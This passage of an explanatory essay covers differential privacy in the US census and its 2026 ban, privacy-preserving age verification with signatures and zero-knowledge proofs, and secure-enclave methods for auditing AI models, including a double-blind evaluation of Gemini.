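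Demographers and officials complained about the accuracy of the test versions. One concern was that the errors differed between large and small places and between mixed and uniform ones. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the Bureau's target for redistricting was that, in areas of 500 people or more, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95 per cent of the time. After more feedback, the Census Bureau (2021) raised ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing.

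Those values are very large. At ε = 19.61, the factor e^ε is about 328 million, so the formal guarantee would allow an attacker to go from one-in-a-million odds to near certainty. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticised the earlier versions for inaccuracy, told News Center Maine that the final setting would not offer much privacy. The National Academies said more mildly that it is hard to know how much protection such values actually provide.

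The strict bound therefore guarantees very little here. But it is a worst case, found by adding up the losses from a huge number of statistics, and the true loss may be much smaller. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024) proves that the guarantee was stronger than the Bureau had stated, so less noise would have given the promised privacy. The better evidence that TopDown protects people comes from a practical test. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated their reconstruction attack, while suppression and stronger swapping either failed or damaged the redistricting data too much. Many of these researchers had worked at the Bureau, so they were partly judging their own system.

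In an independent study, Kenny and colleagues found that the published 2020-style data was about as accurate as swapped data. Both methods usually caused errors no larger than those from undercounting and missing responses, though the errors could be large relative to a small place's population. According to *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025), swapping had also biased statistics, in the opposite direction from TopDown, but people had tended to treat the published figures as the truth. Some of the anger in 2020 probably came from learning that census figures contained noise at all.

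### The 2026 ban

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, coarsening, such as rounding or grouping ages into ranges, is the preferred method, and suppression, or withholding figures, is a last resort. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). It does not affect the 2020 data already published. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, by 2029.

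The order's stated priority is accuracy, but rounding isn't always more accurate than noise. Rounding counts to the nearest ten gives a typical error of about 2.9, twice that of Laplace noise at ε = 1. It also carries no privacy guarantee. The researcher's 39 and 38 would both become 40, but she could still detect the difference by asking for the number of patients who have the disease or belong to a list of six people she knows to be healthy. With her neighbour that number is 45, which rounds to 50, and without him it is 44, which rounds to 40. Readers of a census table can't choose their own questions, but billions of overlapping statistics may let them work out the same kind of fact.

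Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues more generally in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that an attacker can solve a system of equations much more easily when they know every number in it is exact. He expects future releases to be either useless or very unsafe. His prediction may be too strong for national and state figures, where using broad categories loses little information. It is much more plausible for neighbourhoods and small minorities, and the Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes about them.

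The Association of Public Data Users, a group for people who rely on government statistics, reported in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that the ban had indefinitely delayed the one-year results of the American Community Survey and worried even critics of the 2020 method. A lawsuit also challenged both differential privacy and the way the Bureau filled in missing residents of group housing. A federal court dismissed it in February 2026 and again in July, and it is now on appeal at the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*.

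### Training a language model with noise

The same definition applies to a trained model if *M* is the training process and the result is the set of weights. The standard method computes a gradient for each training example and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no example has too much influence. It then sums the gradients and adds noise in proportion to that limit before updating the weights.

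Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and openly available weights, released in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, checked whether it continued with the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation. The method lowered the model's quality to about that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

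The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If somebody's address appears in ten sequences, the limit for all ten together is ε = 20, about the same as for the census, and δ grows too. Google acknowledged that the model can learn a fact that many sequences contain. This is desirable for a fact like the capital of France, but the training process treats often-repeated gossip the same way.

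### Opening one line of a licence

Noise is no use to the barman. He needs one true fact about one person, and a licence that said "probably over 18" would satisfy nobody. What he needs is a way to trust that fact on its own, and digital signatures can provide it. The simplest method is selective disclosure:

1. The licensing authority lists the holder's attributes separately: name, address, date of birth, "over 18: yes" and so on.
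2. It attaches a different random number, called a salt, to each attribute and hashes the two together.
3. It signs the list of hashes and sends the holder's phone the signed list, the attributes and the salts.
4. At the bar, the phone sends the signed list, but only one attribute and its salt.
5. The bar's reader hashes that attribute with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the authority's signature.

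The salts prevent the barman's reader from hashing all of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and seeing which one matches. The phone also signs a fresh random number from the reader, using a key that the authority tied to the licence, so that a copy of the message is useless to anyone else. The signature shows that the right phone is present. To show that the right person is holding it, the phone has to send a photograph or rely on its own lock, which an older brother can open for somebody else.

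Mobile driving licences that follow the international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, can prove that the holder is over a certain age without revealing the birth date only if the authority has signed that fact in advance. If it signed only "over 18" and a shop needs to know whether the customer is over 25, the phone has to reveal the birth date.

### Proving the fact without showing the signature

A zero-knowledge proof removes that restriction. The phone proves that it holds a licence with a valid signature and that the birth date on it is at least 18 years ago, without sending the date, the hashes or the signature.

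A phone can prove that it holds a secret number without revealing it. In a small example, the secret is 7, and the public number that goes with it is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The phone picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The reader replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which it reduces to 3 because powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps. The reader checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ modulo 23, and both are 8.

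A phone that didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the eleven challenges, and real systems use numbers so large that guessing the challenge is hopeless. The reader learns nothing about the 7 because the random 4 hides it. The reader could even have invented the exchange alone by choosing the challenge and answer first and then working out the phone's opening number. An age proof applies the same principle to a much longer calculation, which includes checking the authority's signature and comparing two dates.

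### Age checks in use

The largest test of these methods is in Europe. A 2024 regulation requires every EU member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though using one is voluntary. In July 2025 the European Commission published a blueprint for a separate age-verification app, to be tried first in Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain. The app proves that a user is over 18 without giving the website the user's name or birth date. The first version did this with signed attributes and included zero-knowledge proofs as an experimental addition. Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its own wallet in 2025 and released the code.

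With selective disclosure, the phone shows the same hashes and signature every time, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same customer without knowing who it is. The European app prevents this by using proofs that are issued in batches and used only once each. But the issuer created every proof and could recognise them if a website handed over its records. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers including Anja Lehmann and Anna Lysyanskaya criticised the European wallet on these grounds and recommended anonymous credentials, which use zero-knowledge proofs that look different each time. They were right about the weakness, but governments have been slow to adopt such schemes, partly because the secure chips in existing phones don't support the signatures that some of the schemes need.

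A credential can also report back to its issuer, for example if the reader contacts the issuer to check a licence. The issuer would then learn where people go, whatever proof the phone uses. In 2025 American civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, signed a statement called *No Phone Home* asking governments not to build identity systems that allow such reporting.

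Other criticisms have less to do with cryptography. People without identity papers or a suitable phone can't obtain a proof. Everyone else depends on an issuer that can make mistakes, refuse an application or withdraw a credential. They may also depend on the makers of their phones. When developers of the European app planned to check that Android phones were running software approved by Google, users of other versions of Android objected that they would be shut out. An alternative, such as a card or an in-person check, would help with most of these problems, but only if websites have to accept it.

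More services could also ask for proofs if they are easy to give. A reader that accepts "over 18" can usually request a name as well, and a website with enough power over its users can insist on one, which is artificial bundling again. The European regulation requires businesses to register what information they intend to request from a wallet, but this legal limit works only if somebody enforces it.

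Even when everything works, the barman keeps the fact he was shown. It is much less than a whole licence, but the bar can attach it to a name if the customer pays by card, and a website can store it permanently beside an account that already has an email address and browsing history.

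## Testing AI systems without exposing them

An auditor testing an AI model for safety often wants a single fact about it, such as how often it will explain how to build a weapon. Getting that fact has usually required the auditor or the developer to hand over something much more valuable, which reveals far more than the audit needs. If the developer gives the auditor the model's weights, the auditor can copy them, use the model for anything and train away its refusals. If the auditor sends the developer the test questions, the developer can keep them and train the next model to answer them well.

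Leaked questions are a problem, and the leaks are often accidental. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 language models they examined. They also cite Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that leaks raise test scores, and raise them more in larger models.

An auditor can download an open-weight model and test it in private. For a closed model, auditors mostly send their questions through an API, the interface that paying customers use. Bluemke and colleagues wrote in 2023 that API access solves the copy and bundling problems, because the owner keeps the weights, sets rules for their use and can withdraw access. It solves them only for the owner. The auditor's questions arrive on the company's servers in readable form, and the auditor has to rely on the company's promise not to store them.

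### An auditor who sees only the result

In 2020, Trask and colleagues proposed combining input privacy with output verification. An auditor could then search a company's accounts for signs of fraud, learn only the results, and verify that the agreed search had run correctly.

A credit score may draw on court records, landlords' testimony, insurance histories and sometimes social media profiles, and lenders often don't have to disclose which. Lenders argue that publishing the algorithm would help applicants game it and competitors copy it. With output verification, an outside auditor could check the algorithm for bias while it stayed secret. For example, the auditor might submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and learn only the average difference in score.

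A good result would not show that the lender uses the same algorithm on its customers. For AI models, this is a case of the edit problem, and Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of audited models, with cryptographic evidence that links each answer a user receives to a model in the registry. Someone building an educational app could then check that the version they were using had passed tests for use with children.

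They also apply the other components to AI. Input verification could show researchers which version of a model they had tested, and output privacy could stop them from reconstructing the model from its answers. Flow governance could require several organisations to approve any research on an especially sensitive model.

### LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The first of three trials tested whether outsiders could study what platforms' recommendation systems suggest without receiving users' data. It was a project of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies that opposes extremist content online. New Zealand and France founded the coalition after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The project finished its first phase in November 2023.

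OpenMined describes the design in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, which the British government published. Four outside researchers used OpenMined's PySyft software to send queries to LinkedIn and to Dailymotion, a French video site. A researcher wrote code using mock data with the same structure as the real data, then submitted the code for approval. The company ran the approved code on its own servers and returned only the answer. Differential privacy limited what the answer could reveal about any user.

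LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, a project whose software provided the differential privacy. Each row recorded the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. LinkedIn's data managers set the researchers' privacy budgets.

The researchers found that LinkedIn spread content more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of recommendations (OpenMined, *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*). They also studied whether Dailymotion promotes sexually suggestive videos, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that it did not disproportionately amplify the highly suggestive ones.

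So the method can answer real questions about working systems, although these questions were fairly mild. None of the analyses OpenMined lists concerned terrorist content, even though that was the reason for the project. LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session, so researchers couldn't use it to study what appeared further down. They also had to trust that the logs were complete. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions could stop companies from cheating an audit by deleting records.

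### The 2024 rehearsal

In the Christchurch project, only the platforms had secrets to protect. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute rehearsed a test in which both the model's owner and the tester would have secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models. The Institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of confidential ones. The model and the questions both went into a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

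Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that creating the test, getting both sides to approve it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent.

One run with a tiny model and five questions is weak evidence of how long a serious evaluation would take. It probably underestimates the time people would spend negotiating, because there was little to argue about in protecting GPT-2. The run also didn't keep everything private. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the evaluators could see how the model was built, which a company would normally want to hide.

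### The 2026 double-blind evaluation

On 27 August 2026 Google announced the first test in which a company's model and an evaluator's questions both stayed secret. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues, sets out a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the evaluation code, and both sides agree to go ahead.
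2. One side starts an enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report of the software it is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions to work with.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
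6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they have agreed.

Because the evaluator can't read the blacked-out code, it must be limited in what it can do. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the program without knowing how the developer has arranged the arithmetic.

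Two organisations used the system to test Gemini. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

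OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. The trial shows that the procedure can work with a commercial model. But that post, the technical report and Google's announcement give no scores, so readers cannot tell how safe Gemini is or whether keeping the prompts secret affected its results. The evaluators could have tested the effect of secrecy by comparing the model's results on the reserve prompts with its results on similar published ones.

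"Frontier-class" is also a generous label for a small model from 2025. It ran on a single H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many. Trask, Messing and colleagues leave multi-chip setups for future work. The 2024 team had warned that a cluster of enclaves could leak information about the model through the timing of messages between chips.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

The trial did not fully carry out the sixth step. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor on the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

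According to the technical report, unknown code inside an enclave could copy a user's data and send it out. Honest developers can also expose data by mistake. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of a different enclave system found 28 issues, including eight that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections.

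The operating system caused a smaller problem. Google publishes the system's source code and the fingerprints that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build needs Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can rebuild it and confirm that the fingerprint matches the code.

Google also ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report, so it supplied the model, the cloud and much of the evidence that the cloud was working properly. Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machines. Google had that access, and it was the company the evaluators wanted to keep their questions from.

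None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the trial protected Google's secrets better than the evaluators'. AVERI had no obvious way to reach the weights, while the secrecy of its prompts depended partly on Google's good faith. The trial still protected the evaluators better than an ordinary API against accidental leaks, which are a large part of the problem, because an employee could no longer leak the prompts just by forgetting to turn off logging.

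Some of the remaining gaps look fairly easy to close. The 2024 rehearsal used Microsoft's cloud and attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA, so neither Anthropic nor the Institute controlled the cloud or the attestation services. Google's system can also work with an outside verifier. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed a version in which an Intel service issues the token that gives a program access to confidential data. Rewriting Gemini's proprietary code would be harder.

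The trial solves part of the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer who sees enough to prevent misuse could also misuse what it sees. AVERI never held the weights, so nobody has to make sure it doesn't leak them. But somebody still has to check the enclave, which few outsiders have the skill to do, and somebody has to check AVERI's work. The public can't judge the quality of the prompts because they are secret, and attestation can't show whether AVERI's staff graded the responses well.

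The technical report also doesn't describe a check that Google's customers use the weights the evaluators tested. Google could publish a fingerprint of the tested weights and run its public service in enclaves that report the same fingerprint, much as Bluemke and colleagues proposed with their registry. AVERI could make a rougher check by sending harmless prompts to both versions and comparing the answers.

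An independent review would help too. Half of the technical report's thirty authors, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation, and most of the others work for organisations that took part. OpenMined also names Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders.

### Tests and investigations

A test can only check for things that somebody thought to look for. An investigator inside a company can notice something odd in a model's answers, look through the training records for a cause and then ask the engineers about it. A researcher who needs approval for each query can't easily do this, and the company can see from every request what she is looking for.

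Many people who evaluate AI models want that fuller kind of access. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including internal systems, physical offices and private conversations with staff. Brundage signed it, although he also co-wrote the report on the double-blind trial. In *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI's own scale of audit assurance rises from limited to very high as the auditor's access increases.

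OpenMined's tools are more flexible than this objection assumes. In the 2024 rehearsal, evaluators could write any Python code and import outside packages, provided both sides approved the code before it ran. In principle, an enclave could also run tests that need the weights, such as examining a model's internal activity while it answers. A remote system could serve a university researcher on another continent, whereas companies can admit only a limited number of people to their offices. Employee-level access also brings back the copy problem. The letter makes exceptions for customers' data and allows companies to redact sensitive material before publication.

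But evaluators can't use an enclave to interview an engineer or to learn that a safety team was overruled. Although the letter doesn't measure how much restricted access misses, the objection still seems right if a company offers a double-blind test instead of an investigation. It is much weaker if the company allows both, because an embedded evaluator could look for unexpected problems while a double-blind test measured a known danger with questions the company had never seen.

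### Who decides what to ask

Trask and colleagues raise a more basic objection in their 2020 paper. They call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that one must always ask whom an information flow is ideal for. A malicious company could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, add differential privacy, and then use what it learned to manipulate them. This would leave the users worse off without leaking anyone's personal data.

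The main danger in audits is that the company being audited designs the test. LinkedIn and Dailymotion chose which data to load, and Beers and Toner point out that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner could refuse any question. A company could approve only tests it expected to pass, then advertise the results as independent oversight.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of evaluators' ties to the AI industry, imagines an evaluator who worries that an unflattering report will cost him both a job offer and his next invitation. He thinks the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules cannot stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators. He is writing about evaluators, not encryption, but the point applies equally to an enclave, since a company that dislikes the result can decline to take part next time.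 Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

Better flow governance only partly helps. Cryptography could require both the company and a consumer group to approve each test, which would let the group block a misleading one. But cryptography can't force the owner of a secret to let anyone use it, so the group couldn't make the company run a test that the company had refused.

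Beers and Toner therefore want legal protection for researchers who audit AI systems, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline. One model is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The technology makes such laws easier to defend, because companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse. This argument is strong for platform logs, where the method has worked on real data, but weaker for the largest AI models, which nobody has yet tested this way.

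In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Such standards could specify, for instance, that the company under test must not run the attestation service, but a company could still refuse the test.
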